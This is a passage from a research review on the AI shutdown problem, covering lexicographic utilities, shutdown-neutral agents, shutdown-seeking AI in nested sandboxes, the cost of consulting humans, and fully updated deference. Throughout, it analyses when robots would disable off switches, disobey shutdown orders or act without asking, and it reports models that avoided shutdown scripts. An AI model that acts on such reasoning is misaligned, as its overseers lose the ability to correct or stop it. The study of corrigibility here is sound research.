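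Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, compare outcomes lexicographically, as a dictionary orders words, instead of using finite weights. Ordinary utilities are Archimedean, which means that enough copies of a small gain outweigh any large loss. With a lexicographic ordering, the robot looks first at whether it has followed the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. Multiplying the stakes of the task by any number therefore doesn't change whether the robot follows the instruction.

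One paper first assumes that the human's preferences about shutdown are independent of her preferences about the task. Utility is then the sum of a shutdown part and a task part, and the paper proves that a robot with such a utility can't be both useful and willing to shut down. To avoid this result, the shutdown part must depend on what the human has said, so that being off is better after she says "shut down" and being on is better otherwise. The paper adds that this simple idea is hard to learn from data about people's preferences.

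Lexicographic rankings have a well-known problem with small probabilities. If obeying shutdown instructions has absolute priority, reducing the chance of missing an instruction by one in a billion outweighs any benefit from the task. A robot that can always reduce that chance by checking its microphone once more would never start work. Ignoring differences below a threshold would solve this, and Nayebi suggests a threshold for the low-impact score. But the designers then have to choose a number again, and the robot may ignore risks just under the threshold even when the stakes are very high.

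Telling a system that shutdown has priority is a much weaker measure than building that priority into its objective. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that Grok 4 still avoided shutdown in 2 per cent of trials after being told that shutdown came before literally everything else. Benavoli and colleagues cite another finding from the experiment, that most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which should outrank the user's messages, than when it was in the user's message.

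### Agents with no preference about when they stop

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes removing the incentive that a penalty would have to outweigh. In 2024 he proved a theorem about agents that can affect how likely someone is to press their shutdown button. He assumes that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by backward induction, and cares about tampering with the button only because of what follows. Under these and three further assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without shutdown. If it prefers what happens after shutdown, it will press the button itself.

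Thornley's solution is an agent that has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is a complete course of events up to shutdown. It prefers more work to less within a given running time but has no preference between a short run and a long one. Suppose that disabling the switch would raise the chance of a long run from 10 to 90 per cent at a cost of c. Whether the run is long or short, the agent is c worse off than in a run of the same length with the switch intact. Because the agent compares only runs of the same length, the higher chance of a long run does not offset the cost, and any c above zero deters it, however high the stakes.

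The same comparison shows that the cost can't be zero or negative. If disabling the switch brings a slight benefit, as in Carey's example of reusable hardware, the agent is better off disabling it, whatever the length.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents of this kind in 2026 in gridworlds, small mazes in which an agent collects coins and can change how long the game lasts. Their training method rewards two things. One is neutrality, which they measure as

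−Σ Pr(length) × log₂ Pr(length)

One measure is highest when the agent makes every available game length equally likely. The other, usefulness, is the share of the available coins that the agent collects given how long the game lasts. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform badly whenever running longer would let them do more good. If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers nine, a neutral agent that plays perfectly collects five on average, while an ordinary agent extends the game and collects nine. Both get a perfect score for usefulness, and the gap in coins grows without limit as the long game's reward rises. Thorstad compares the neutral agent's reasoning to that of a tax dodger who argues that he will be richer for not having paid, whether or not he goes to jail.

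Cullen and colleagues are aware of this, as Thorstad acknowledges, and note that the expected number of coins is closer to what people usually mean by usefulness. The loss arises because the agent won't work to extend its own running time. It disappears on tasks where the agent has no influence over how long it runs, so designers could limit the loss by choosing such tasks.

Thorstad also doubts that this cost is necessary. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that cares about human preferences should respond to it even if it would rather continue. Thorstad's dog, for example, would prefer to eat what he has found on the pavement, but drops it when told to. This is essentially the argument of the off-switch game, and it has the same weakness, because Carey's faulty system also treats instructions as evidence, yet no instruction could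 change its choice. Thorstad accepts that agents might resist shutdown if they were badly confused about human preferences or indifferent to them, but thinks those who fear catastrophe still have to show that such agents are likely.

### Shutdown as the goal

Designers could reward the robot for being off instead of penalising it for disabling its switch. In Carey's game, a large reward for shutting down makes the system shut down even when it has no fault, so nobody gets any use from it. A related problem arises in the off-switch game. Suppose the robot in the running example receives b points whenever it ends up off, whoever switches it off, and the human decides by tossing a coin. Deferring is then worth 2 + b/2, acting is worth 4, and switching itself off is worth b. The robot acts if b is below 4 and switches itself off if b is above 4, so it never strictly prefers to defer. If it cannot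 switch itself off, it defers when b is above 4.

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson's 2025 paper on "shutdown-seeking AI" and Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* get around this by putting the off switch out of the robot's reach. The AI's main goal is to be off, and it helps people if it can't achieve that. Its operators can also promise to switch it off in return for good work. In Conitzer's version, the AI runs inside two nested sandboxes (closed software environments), with the off switch in the space between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as its builders can make it, while the inner one is deliberately weak so that any dangerous ability gives the AI a quick way out of it. For instance, the operators could set up a public website and shut the AI down at the first visit. An AI that gained free access to the web, or could persuade somebody to visit the site, would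 then use that ability to get itself shut down.

Conitzer offers an informal theorem that people using this method will never create a dangerous AI. It assumes that

- for every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is enough to escape from the inner sandbox;
- people will test an AI between these two levels before they build a dangerous one;
- this AI will escape and press the switch immediately;
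- people will then stop building stronger systems.

The proof is that before building a dangerous AI, people would have tested a weaker one that escaped and switched itself off, and would have stopped development at that point. Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and presents the theorem mainly to show what could go wrong.

An AI that wants to be shut down may choose a destructive way to achieve this. It could threaten people until they press the switch, or launch other AI systems to make sure that it stays off. Thornley therefore requires that an agent not try to bring about its own shutdown, as do Soares and colleagues. Thorstad drops this requirement, arguing that encouraging shutdown may be desirable when the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. Conitzer proposes making the harmless route the easiest one. An AI that could manipulate people should already have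 been able to leave the inner sandbox by solving a puzzle that takes less skill.

This works only if the designers have thought of every dangerous ability in advance, and it also depends on what they do after a shutdown. An AI that keeps switching itself off earns its owners nothing, so they will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and start it again. If they do this before finding out how it escaped, they remove the protection the weak sandbox was meant to provide. Conitzer expects competition between developers to increase the temptation, and notes that any approach that relies on people shutting down a worrying system faces a similar problem.

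## A cost for asking the human

When the robot defers, somebody has to read its proposal and reach a decision, and the work stops in the meantime. Let k be the cost of this, in the same units as U, and suppose that the robot's payoff falls by k whenever it defers. Deferring is then worth E[πU] − k. (As before, figures without a named source are new calculations.)

### Why the basic result needs free answers

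Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their argument for deferring "exactly analogous to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information". I. J. Good published the best-known proof of that theorem in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, says that Frank Ramsey had the result earlier in an unpublished note, and identifies a 1931 paper by Hosiasson as another forerunner.

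Good's agent can choose between its options now, or first observe something and then choose. If it chooses now, it gets the highest expected utility that any option has on its present beliefs. If it observes first, it expects

Σ p(e) × (highest expected utility of any option, given e)

where the sum runs over the possible observations e. Good proved that this sum is never smaller than the value of choosing now. The option that looks best now is still available after the observation, and an agent that took it regardless would do just as well on average as one that hadn't looked. The freedom to change its mind can only help.

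In the running example, this sum is 8, the value of deferring to a rational human, and the best immediate choice is worth 4.

The theorem requires the observation to be free. If it costs k, the agent can be up to k worse off for making it. A confident robot gains very little by asking a rational human, so any positive k stops some robots from asking. A robot that is 99 per cent sure that its action is worth +10 rather than −20 gains 0.2 by asking, so it will act without asking if k is above 0.2.

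### How asking costs and disabling costs combine

With a cost c for disabling the switch as well, the incentive to defer becomes

Δ = min( c − k − E[(1 − π)U], E[πU] − k )

In the running example, deferring is worth 8 − 12ε − k. It is at least as good as acting when

12ε + k ≤ 4 + c

and at least as good as switching off when

12ε + k ≤ 8

The robot defers only if both conditions hold. The table gives the highest asking cost at which it does.

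| Error rate ε | c = 0 | c = 2 | c = 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The robot's choice between deferring and acting depends only on the difference between k, the cost of asking the human, and c, the cost of bypassing the human. If k is 3, designers can cancel its effect on this choice by setting c to 3. They can't use c to offset k when the robot chooses between deferring and switching off, because neither option incurs c. Suppose the human errs 10 per cent of the time and both costs are 7. Deferring is then worth −0.2 and acting −3, so the robot switches itself off, which is worth 0.

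If k measures a real loss of the human's time and the robot's beliefs are accurate, the robot is right to skip questions that cost more than they are worth. An overconfident robot skips too many. For example, suppose the robot is 99 per cent sure of its action when such actions are good only 80 per cent of the time, and a question to a rational human costs 0.5. The robot expects the question to save 0.2, so it acts without asking. The question would have saved 4 on average, so the human is 3.5 worse off on average. The robot would have asked if bypassing her had carried a cost of more than 0.3.

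### An assistant that asks about everything

In the post *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave trace the cost of asking to human error. People judge long plans badly, so one remedy is to approve only plans in which the robot asks permission before each small step. The number of questions then grows in proportion to the length of the task. They imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a soapy plate or touches a couch cushion. It would probably never do anything unwanted, but it would demand so much attention that it would be practically useless. An optimal assistant therefore weighs the cost of each question against the value of the answer, and sometimes takes an action of uncertain value without giving anyone the chance to stop it.

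Suppose the robot carries out 200 small actions a day, each with a 1 per cent chance of doing 2 units of damage, and each question costs 0.1 units. Asking a rational human about all of them would prevent 4 units of damage a day on average and cost 20. If one action had a 1 per cent chance of doing 100 units of damage, asking about it would prevent 1 unit on average, which is well worth the cost.

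Freedman and Gleave ask whether this robot is corrigible. It makes the move that counts as incorrigible in the original game, but it still values feedback and shuts down when told to. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, and note that the incorrigible agents in their examples typically pause or become cautious rather than carry out a plan the human has rejected. This offers little reassurance when the robot doesn't ask, because the human then has no chance to reject its plan.

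The difficulty arises partly because the basic game treats disconnecting the switch and failing to consult as the same move. A lock makes the switch harder to disconnect but has no effect on a robot that picks up a mug without asking, so this kind of c does not offset k. A penalty for every unapproved action does offset k, but it also brings back the pointless questions. In the household example, any penalty above 0.08 makes the robot ask about all 200 actions.

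### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, includes a cost for consulting the human in a game with many steps. At each step, an AI system with a fixed, already trained policy proposes an action. The AI chooses whether to "play" (carry out the action) or "ask", and at the same time the human chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The human can substitute another action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and she oversees. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

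The main theorem concerns an AI that switches from asking to playing in one situation. If the change doesn't make the AI worse off, it doesn't make the human worse off either. This holds under two conditions:

- The game is a Markov potential game. When either player changes strategy, a single shared function, the potential, must change by exactly as much as that player's own value.
- The part of the human's value that the potential leaves out does not fall when the AI plays instead of asking. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption.

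The proof first shows that if the AI does no worse by playing, the potential has not fallen. It then shows that the human's value changes by the same amount as the potential, plus a remainder that is nonnegative under the ask-burden assumption.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the human the same reward. The theorem is then trivial, as the paper more or less acknowledges, because the two values are the same number. The paper also offers a version with different rewards, in which overseeing always means shutdown, only the human bears the asking cost, and the proposed action is worth at least as much to her as to the AI. The proof for this version assumes that a potential exists. In a single round, however, a potential exists only if the action is worth exactly the same to both players. (If the players change their moves one at a time until the game is back where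 it started, a potential requires the gains and losses of whoever moved to sum to zero. Here they sum to the difference between the two values.) The theorem therefore doesn't cover an action that the AI values and the human doesn't, which is the case behind most worries about off switches.

A weaker result allows for some disagreement. If each player's reward differs from a shared reward by at most κ per step, a change that benefits the AI can leave the human worse off by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is again the weight of the next step relative to the present one. With γ = 0.99 this is 400κ, so the bound permits large losses even when the disagreement is small.

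In the shared-reward version, both players lose k when the AI asks, m when the human oversees, and a penalty when an unsafe action goes ahead. The best joint strategy is certain to be safe if the penalty exceeds

(k + m) / ((1 − γ)η)

where η is the smallest chance of an unsafe action under any strategy that isn't completely safe. Doubling the cost of consultation doubles the penalty that designers need. The formula also assumes that η is above zero, which rules out players who can randomise freely and so make the risk as small as they like.

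Overman and Bayati first tested the shared reward in a gridworld. They trained an AI to follow efficient paths to a goal, then put lava in three places on its route. The simulated human could recognise danger but didn't know the way, so her corrections were random safe moves. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1, and entering lava carried a penalty of 50. Within 2,500 rounds of training, the violation rate fell from about 15 per cent to zero, and both players' intervention rates fell from about 50 to 28 per cent.

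The larger experiment used 144 office and household tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark for AI assistants that use software tools. In one task, a user asks the assistant to give smart-lock access to everyone invited to a party by email, starting at 8 pm. The assistant could let in the wrong people (probability 0.8) or leave their access open forever (probability 0.75), and each mistake costs 40. Asking and overseeing cost 3 each. The expected payoff is −32 for an assistant that never asks and about −18 for one that always asks. The paper's figure for asking only at the two risky steps is about +21, but the accounting used for the assistant that always asks gives between 10.5 and 12.6. Selective asking is still clearly the best of the three strategies.

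Overman and Bayati separately trained two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, and had one play the AI and the other play the human. On 30 tasks held back from training, their average reward rose from about −20 to +8.4. At risky steps, the AI asked 99.4 per cent of the time and the human stepped in 99.8 per cent of the time. At safe steps, the rates were 3.9 and 2.7 per cent.

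These results show that two models can learn to coordinate, but the test was easy in two relevant ways. Oversight always worked, so the overseer could not make the kind of mistake that ε measures. Safe steps carried no risk and risky ones carried at least a 50 per cent chance of a large loss, so the models never had to judge a step with a small chance of harm, where the cost of asking matters most. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real human overseers to future work.

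### When every message has a cost

In the signalling game of Benavoli and colleagues, the human first sends the robot comparisons, such as between risotto recipes, at a cost that grows with their number. This cost is the same whatever the robot does next, so it doesn't affect the robot's choice. Deferring requires one more message, whose cost corresponds to k.

With this cost, a robot that is certain of the human's utility never defers, even if she is rational, whereas without the cost it would be indifferent. An uncertain robot defers only if the expected gain is at least as large as the cost of the extra message. Whether a robot defers therefore depends heavily on how it represents its uncertainty. In 1,000 simulated cases with free messages, a robot that kept only a single best estimate of her taste never deferred, but robots that tracked their uncertainty, even roughly, sometimes did.

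The model's measure of the cost is less convincing. Comparisons show which recipe she prefers but not by how many units, so Benavoli and colleagues set the cost in proportion to the size of the status quo's utility. Setting that utility to zero, as the original game does for being off, makes the cost of a message zero too.

They conclude that a human who wants to preserve the off switch "should not penalise messaging". She can avoid adding a penalty, but answering still takes her time. If the robot ignores a real cost, it asks too often. In the running example, a robot that assumes asking a rational human costs nothing will ask even when a question costs her 5, which leaves her with 3 instead of the 4 she would have had if it had acted. She can lose at most k per question this way, which may be acceptable if she doubts the robot's judgement.

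### Agents that do not value learning

Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a robot may refuse to defer even when asking costs nothing, partly because it may not value learning. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by conditionalisation, exactly as probability theory prescribes. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and others allow an agent to hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Agents that follow these theories sometimes turn down free information, for instance because it might mislead them. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, and an advanced AI would know that its updating could go wrong. Neth has shown elsewhere that an agent with such doubts can have good reason to reject free information.

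This objection has less force in the off-switch game than against Good's theorem. If asking is free, deferring to a rational human yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. Whatever U is, this is at least as good as acting or being off, so an agent doesn't need to maximise expected utility to accept deferring. How the robot updates doesn't matter either, as long as the human's decision takes effect automatically. In a footnote, Neth connects information aversion with the version in which the robot hears the answer and then decides for itself. A robot that distrusts its own updating has a reason to prefer the automatic version.

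Once asking has a cost or the human can err, deferring is no longer always the best choice, and the robot's attitude to risk matters, though it doesn't necessarily make the robot bypass her. A common way to give extra weight to bad outcomes is to square the probability of doing better than each of them. In the running example, a robot that does this values acting at −20 + 0.8² × 30 = −0.8, so it would rather be off. If asking has no cost, it defers up to an error rate of about 35 per cent and switches itself off beyond that. If it is 99 per cent sure that its action is good, it starts to bypass her at an error rate of about 2 per cent, almost the same as for a robot that maximises expected utility.

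Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended Good's theorem to agents that use Richard Jeffrey's rule to update on evidence they aren't sure of. The extension applies to a robot that is unsure what it heard, but not to one that is unsure how it will respond.

### Answers that may be misleading

Neth's other objection is that the robot may value learning but doubt that the human's answer reveals what she wants. It might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Neth adapts an example from Stuart Russell, in which an assistant called Rob considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If the answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books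 without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. Even if her answer were always right, Rob would book without asking if the question cost more than 0.5.

Good's theorem still holds for Rob, because it applies to learning Alice's answer and then deciding. When Rob defers, her answer is final, so he can't hear a no and book anyway. At ε = 0.02, a no means there is about an 84 per cent chance that she dislikes the hotel. Booking is still worth about 2.8 on average, since a hotel she likes is worth 45 on average and one she dislikes is worth −5. Rob would therefore book whatever she answered, so listening and then deciding is worth 40, the same as not listening, while deferring is worth slightly less.

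The 1.2 per cent figure rests on Alice being as likely to misjudge a wonderful hotel as one she hardly cares about. If she is noisily rational instead, Rob keeps asking until β reaches about 6.6. At that point her answer is wrong about 8 per cent of the time, but most of her mistakes concern hotels that make little difference to her. If the two share a payoff, strategic lies are also less of a worry than Neth suggests. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an honest message is then her best choice, except where random errors in her judgement interfere.

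These points raise the error rate Rob tolerates, but they don't restore the guarantee. For any fixed error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot will act without asking. Neth rejects making the robot ignore the possibility of misleading answers, because such a robot would have a poor model of human psychology and do badly at many useful tasks. Neth also responds to the objection that failures might be rare, arguing that a single one could be irreversible and that misleading signals about preferences are common.

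Neth also considers a robot with a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. High stakes alone don't make such a robot less likely to ask. If it is 99 per cent sure that the plan is worth +10 but sees a 1 per cent chance of −500, it tolerates an error rate of about a third before it stops asking. If it believes the worst case is only −20, it tolerates about 2 per cent. Its willingness to ask depends on its prior belief about how much people might mind an orange sky. Neth argues that this defeats the purpose of the off-switch game, which was to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, because a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify.

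## More actions for the robot, more replies for the human

The basic game gives the robot one action to carry out and the human two replies. Extra options can enter it in four ways:

- The robot may have several tasks to choose from.
- The human may be able to do more than allow or forbid when the robot asks.
- The game may go on after she has refused, so that the robot can try something else.
- The robot may have a way of finding out what she wants without asking her.

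Whether an extra option makes the robot more or less willing to defer depends largely on who can use it. Take the running example (+10 with probability 0.8, −20 with probability 0.2) and add a safe action that is certain to be worth 5. If only the robot can choose the safe action, it can get 5 without asking, where it used to get 4, and deferring has more to beat. If the human can choose it too, deferring improves by more. She picks the risky action when it is good and the safe one when it is bad, which is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 as long as she makes no mistakes. A mistake here means picking the worse of the two. (As before, figures without a named source are new calculations.)

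| Who can choose the safe action | Value of deferring | Best result without asking | Highest ε at which the robot defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 8 − 12ε | 4 | 0.33 |
| The robot only | 8 − 12ε | 5 | 0.25 |
| The robot and the human | 9 − 9ε | 5 | 0.44 |
| The human only | 9 − 9ε | 4 | 0.56 |

The last row covers the case where the human knows a way of doing the job that the robot hasn't thought of, and the robot expects her to know one.

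### More tasks for the robot

With a rational human, the original theorem still holds when the robot has extra tasks. Proposing any given action is at least as good as carrying it out unasked, so the robot never loses by proposing the action it would otherwise have taken. It may do better by proposing a different one. In the example above, a robot deciding alone would choose the safe action. With a rational human to consult, it proposes the risky one, which is then worth 8 because she will stop it if it is bad.

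Extra actions become a problem when the human makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the number of actions in their simulation of a robot built for many customers, and plotted the value the robot produced against its incentive to defer. When the robot had more actions, its designers had to give up more value to get the same incentive. The researchers conclude that keeping a system open to oversight is likely to become harder as its decisions become more complex.

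Selection is probably part of the reason. Suppose that the robot's estimates of its actions' values are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, that its belief about each action has variance σ² = 1, and that the human is noisily rational with β = 1. Under Agrawal and colleagues' rule, the robot acts without asking when its best estimate exceeds σ²/(2β) = 0.5. The best estimate tends to rise with the number of actions, so the robot acts without asking more often.

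| Number of actions | Chance that the robot acts without asking | Belief variance needed to bring the chance back to 30.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 52.2% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 84.2% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 97.5% | 3.6 |

Designers could restore the robot's willingness to ask by inflating its uncertainty, as in the right-hand column. With ten actions, however, in about two thirds of its decisions the robot would then ask even though acting at once would be better for the human. For instance, when its best estimate is 1.5, asking loses about 0.18 on average because the human sometimes stops a good action.

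None of this harms her if the robot's estimates are sound. It asks less often because it usually has a better action available. But choosing among many actions magnifies any overconfidence. Suppose the true values follow a standard normal distribution and the robot measures each with an error of the same variance. A well-calibrated robot would halve every measurement. A robot that doesn't adjust its measurements is right on average about a single action, but it overestimates the action it picks by 0.40 when choosing from two, by 0.82 when choosing from five and by 1.09 when choosing from ten. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It lends some support to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' remark that an overconfident system will be hard to correct.

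### A longer menu for the human

Now suppose the robot doesn't know which of its actions are better. Each has a value drawn from a standard normal distribution, so choosing one without asking the human is worth 0 on average. If a rational human can only accept or reject a single proposal, deferring to her is worth 0.40, however many actions there are. If she can pick the action she likes best, or none, deferring is worth 0.68 with two actions, 1.17 with five and 1.54 with ten. All of this value comes from her knowledge, and she can use more of it when she has more actions to choose from.

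In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, when the robot asks, the overseer can replace its proposed action with any available action or switch the robot off.

People find long menus harder, of course. In the example, a human who chooses at random 10 per cent of the time from two actions is still better off with ten, unless she then chooses at random more than about 60 per cent of the time. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, work out a best length for the menu in a different kind of model. Their robot has no beliefs about what the human actually wants. It tries to give her as much power as possible, which they measure in bits as

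log₂ Σ (probability that she attains the goal)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals she might have. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that a few reliable options count for more than many uncertain ones. When every option on a menu of k serves a different goal, they assume that she picks the one she wants with probability

e^b / (e^b + k − 1)

where b measures how accurately she chooses. (They call it β, but it runs the opposite way to the β used here.) The best menu then has about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1) options. With ζ = 2, their preferred value, and b = 2, that is six options, and she picks the right one only 60 per cent of the time. Their robot therefore accepts a good many mistakes in return for a wide choice. A designer who cared about the cost of a wrong choice would want a shorter menu, because this measure of power treats missing a trivial goal and missing a vital one alike.

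Extra replies also help only if the human knows what they do. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the robot can perform task A or task B, and the human wants one of them. If the robot labels two buttons and commits to obeying them, a fully rational human has 1 bit of power. If it performs one of the tasks without asking, she has 0 bits. If it offers two unlabelled buttons and plans to respond to them, she presses at random and has −1 bit, which by this measure is worse than having no choice.

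### Carrying on after a refusal

Freedman and Gleave extend the off-switch game to 100 rounds and give the robot two actions. The human loses 1 unit each time the robot takes action a and gains 1 unit each time it takes action b, but the robot doesn't know this. In their version, her order to shut down doesn't physically switch the robot off, so the robot decides whether to obey.

The robot proposes a, and the human tells it to shut down. In a single round it would obey, because it has learned that a isn't worth doing and has nothing else to gain. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing this round and propose b in the next. She approves b, so ignoring her order gains 99 for both of them. The robot would disobey even if it saw only a small chance that b was good. If it sees a 1 per cent chance that b is worth +1 per round, and expects her to reject b otherwise, staying on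 is worth 0.99 on average and obeying is worth 0.

The order fails because she has only two replies, so "shut down" has to mean both "don't do that" and "stop altogether". Freedman and Gleave fix this by adding a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the robot on. A rational human says "wait" if some other action is worth doing. If she says "shut down", the robot can conclude that it has nothing useful left to do, so it has no reason to disobey.

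This repair can fail once she can make mistakes. Suppose the robot thinks b is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and that she confuses "wait" with "shut down" 1 per cent of the time. When the robot hears "shut down", there is a 1 per cent chance that b is good. If it trusts her to judge b correctly later, disobeying is again worth 0.99, unless disobedience itself has a cost.

The robot could ask the human to confirm her order. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, consider a human who wants A or B and says the wrong one 10 per cent of the time. The robot commits to carrying out an order once she has confirmed it a set number of times, and it starts over if her answers disagree. One confirmation raises the chance that it does what she wants from 90 to 98.8 per cent, and two raise it to 99.9 per cent.

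Each confirmation also takes time. For a human who discounts each step of delay by 1 per cent, the best number of confirmations is one. The 2025 paper got two from the same figures because it left out the delay in the final, successful round. In both versions the robot eventually obeys, since a command it never carried out would give the human no power.

In Freedman and Gleave's game, asking the human to confirm a shutdown order once would cut the chance of a mistaken order from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent, if her mistakes are independent. Disobeying would then be worth only about 0.01, and a very small penalty for disobedience would outweigh it. But if she gave the wrong order because she had misunderstood the situation, she would probably confirm it.

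### A pause button and a destroy button

A robot can have a reason to resist a permanent order even when the human can enforce it. Suppose the robot in the running example will do later work worth 10 if it is still running. A pause that stops only the present action leaves this work intact, so the robot still defers up to the usual error rate of 1/3. If the only switch is permanent, a wrongful shutdown also destroys the later work. Deferring is then worth 16 − 18ε and acting is worth 14, so the robot defers only up to an error rate of 1/9.

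A permanent switch is also less useful to the human. If the robot's later work were worth more than 20, even a rational human would let the bad action go ahead rather than lose the robot. The contextual-bandit game avoids this problem because "off" lasts for only one round, but an owner who wants to retire the robot permanently would need another way to do it.

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham modeled a robot that can enable or disable both a pause button and a destroy button. The human presses an enabled button with a fixed probability at each step, and she can undo a pause but not destruction. She can attain y goals with the robot's help and a smaller number, x, without it. Being able to pause the robot adds one goal to the total, and being able to destroy it adds another.

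In their numerical example, y is 100, she presses each working button 1 per cent of the time, and the robot gives each step 0.99 times the weight of the one before. The robot disables both buttons only if x is about 1 or less, meaning she can do almost nothing without the robot. For x between about 1 and 100, it enables only the pause button. It never enables both, because x would have to be above 100. If she is a tenth as likely to use the destroy button, the robot enables both once x reaches about 92.

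A rough calculation explains the figure of 92. With these settings, the robot's loss at each step is 1 divided by the number of goals the human can attain. The destroy button raises this number from 101 to 102, which lowers the loss by about 0.0001 per step. Destruction at x = 92 would raise the loss from 1/102 to 1/92 at every later step, which adds up to about 0.1 after discounting. A 0.1 per cent chance of losing 0.1 is an expected loss of 0.0001, so the two effects cancel.

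The 2026 paper states the result more generally. For most settings, the robot disables the destroy button, and it enables the pause button unless the human is too likely to press either button or the robot's help makes too much difference to her. So a robot that believes it is more useful is less willing to let her pause it.

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because the human's choice carries information about whether the robot is doing harm. Heitzig and Potham's model leaves this reason out, since the human presses the button with fixed probabilities. Their robot instead keeps the pause button because being able to press it is one of the things the human might want.

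The model also assumes that she is better off with the robot than without it. A robot that was wrong about this would disable the destroy button when she needed it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will one day start acting at random, or even reducing people's power. They intend this to protect people from system failure and from depending too much on the system, but it might also give the robot a reason to leave the destroy button working.

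### Learning without asking

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot might disable its off switch and learn about U in some other way. They don't analyse this possibility, but the running example shows when it would happen.

Suppose the robot can find out for certain whether its action is good, at a cost of ℓ. It then acts if the action is good and does nothing if it is bad, which is worth 8 − ℓ. Deferring is worth 8 − 12ε, so learning is better whenever

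ℓ < 12ε

If the human errs 10 per cent of the time, the robot prefers its own investigation as long as this costs less than 1.2. With a rational human, it never gains by investigating. Adding the cost c for disabling the switch and the cost k for asking changes the condition to

ℓ + c < 12ε + k

The investigation can be worthwhile even if it is sometimes wrong. If it gives the wrong answer with probability δ, the robot loses a further 12δ on average. An investigation that lowers the payoff by 0.5 and is wrong 5 per cent of the time lowers it by 1.1 in total, which is still better than asking a human who is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

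The robot can investigate without first disabling the switch. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the human will wrongly stop it while it investigates, leaving the switch connected lowers its expected payoff by 0.4, so it will leave the switch alone if c is above 0.4. Its incentive to disable the switch is greater after it investigates, because a robot that has learned that its action is worth +10 will bypass a human who errs 10 per cent of the time unless c is at least 1. Clark concludes that deference depends on where else an agent can get its information, as well as on how well calibrated its uncertainty is.

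### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to building safety on uncertainty takes this reasoning to its limit. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* starts with an AI that considers three utility functions equally likely to be the right one. No outcome does well under all three. The AI starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers moving towards the shutdown button, and infers that the first is wrong and the other two are equally likely. It could then pursue either of these, aim for a compromise between them, or shut down and let the humans pursue their own values.

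Shutting down can be the AI's best option even if humans are less capable than the AI. Suppose the AI is unsure which of two functions is right. If it optimizes for one, it scores 100 under that function and 0 under the other, while a compromise scores 50 under both. The humans know which function is right and can score 70 under it. Since 70 is better than 50, the AI shuts down willingly.

Arbital then adds the option to avoid shutdown, gather evidence until the question is settled, and act on the answer. In the example, this is worth 100 minus the utility lost in gathering the evidence, so the AI resists shutdown if that loss is less than 30. An AI that foresees that it will know enough later has a reason to resist now, while it is still uncertain.

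Arbital argues that trying to prevent this by making the AI believe it can't learn the answer by observation would also remove its reason to defer to humans. The AI defers to them because it thinks that what they do depends on which function is right, and if so, watching them is informative. If no evidence of any kind could settle the matter, the AI would maximise the average of the remaining functions, as if that were a fixed goal.

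On this view, it would help if the AI expected its own conclusions to be wrong even after considering all the evidence, including the fact that humans want to shut it down. Arbital likens this to Death in Damascus, a decision theory puzzle in which a man must choose between two cities, knowing from a reliable prediction that Death will be waiting in whichever he picks. Nobody has turned the comparison into a working design.

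In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell briefly discuss the problem. Russell replies that continuing to observe is itself an action, so a robot in the off-switch game would announce it and let the human decide, unless it was already certain of her answer. He sees no problem if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, and if it isn't, the robot has a reason to ask. His argument is correct if the human is rational, but if she might wrongly refuse, a robot confident in the value of observing does worse by asking, for the same reason as in the running example.

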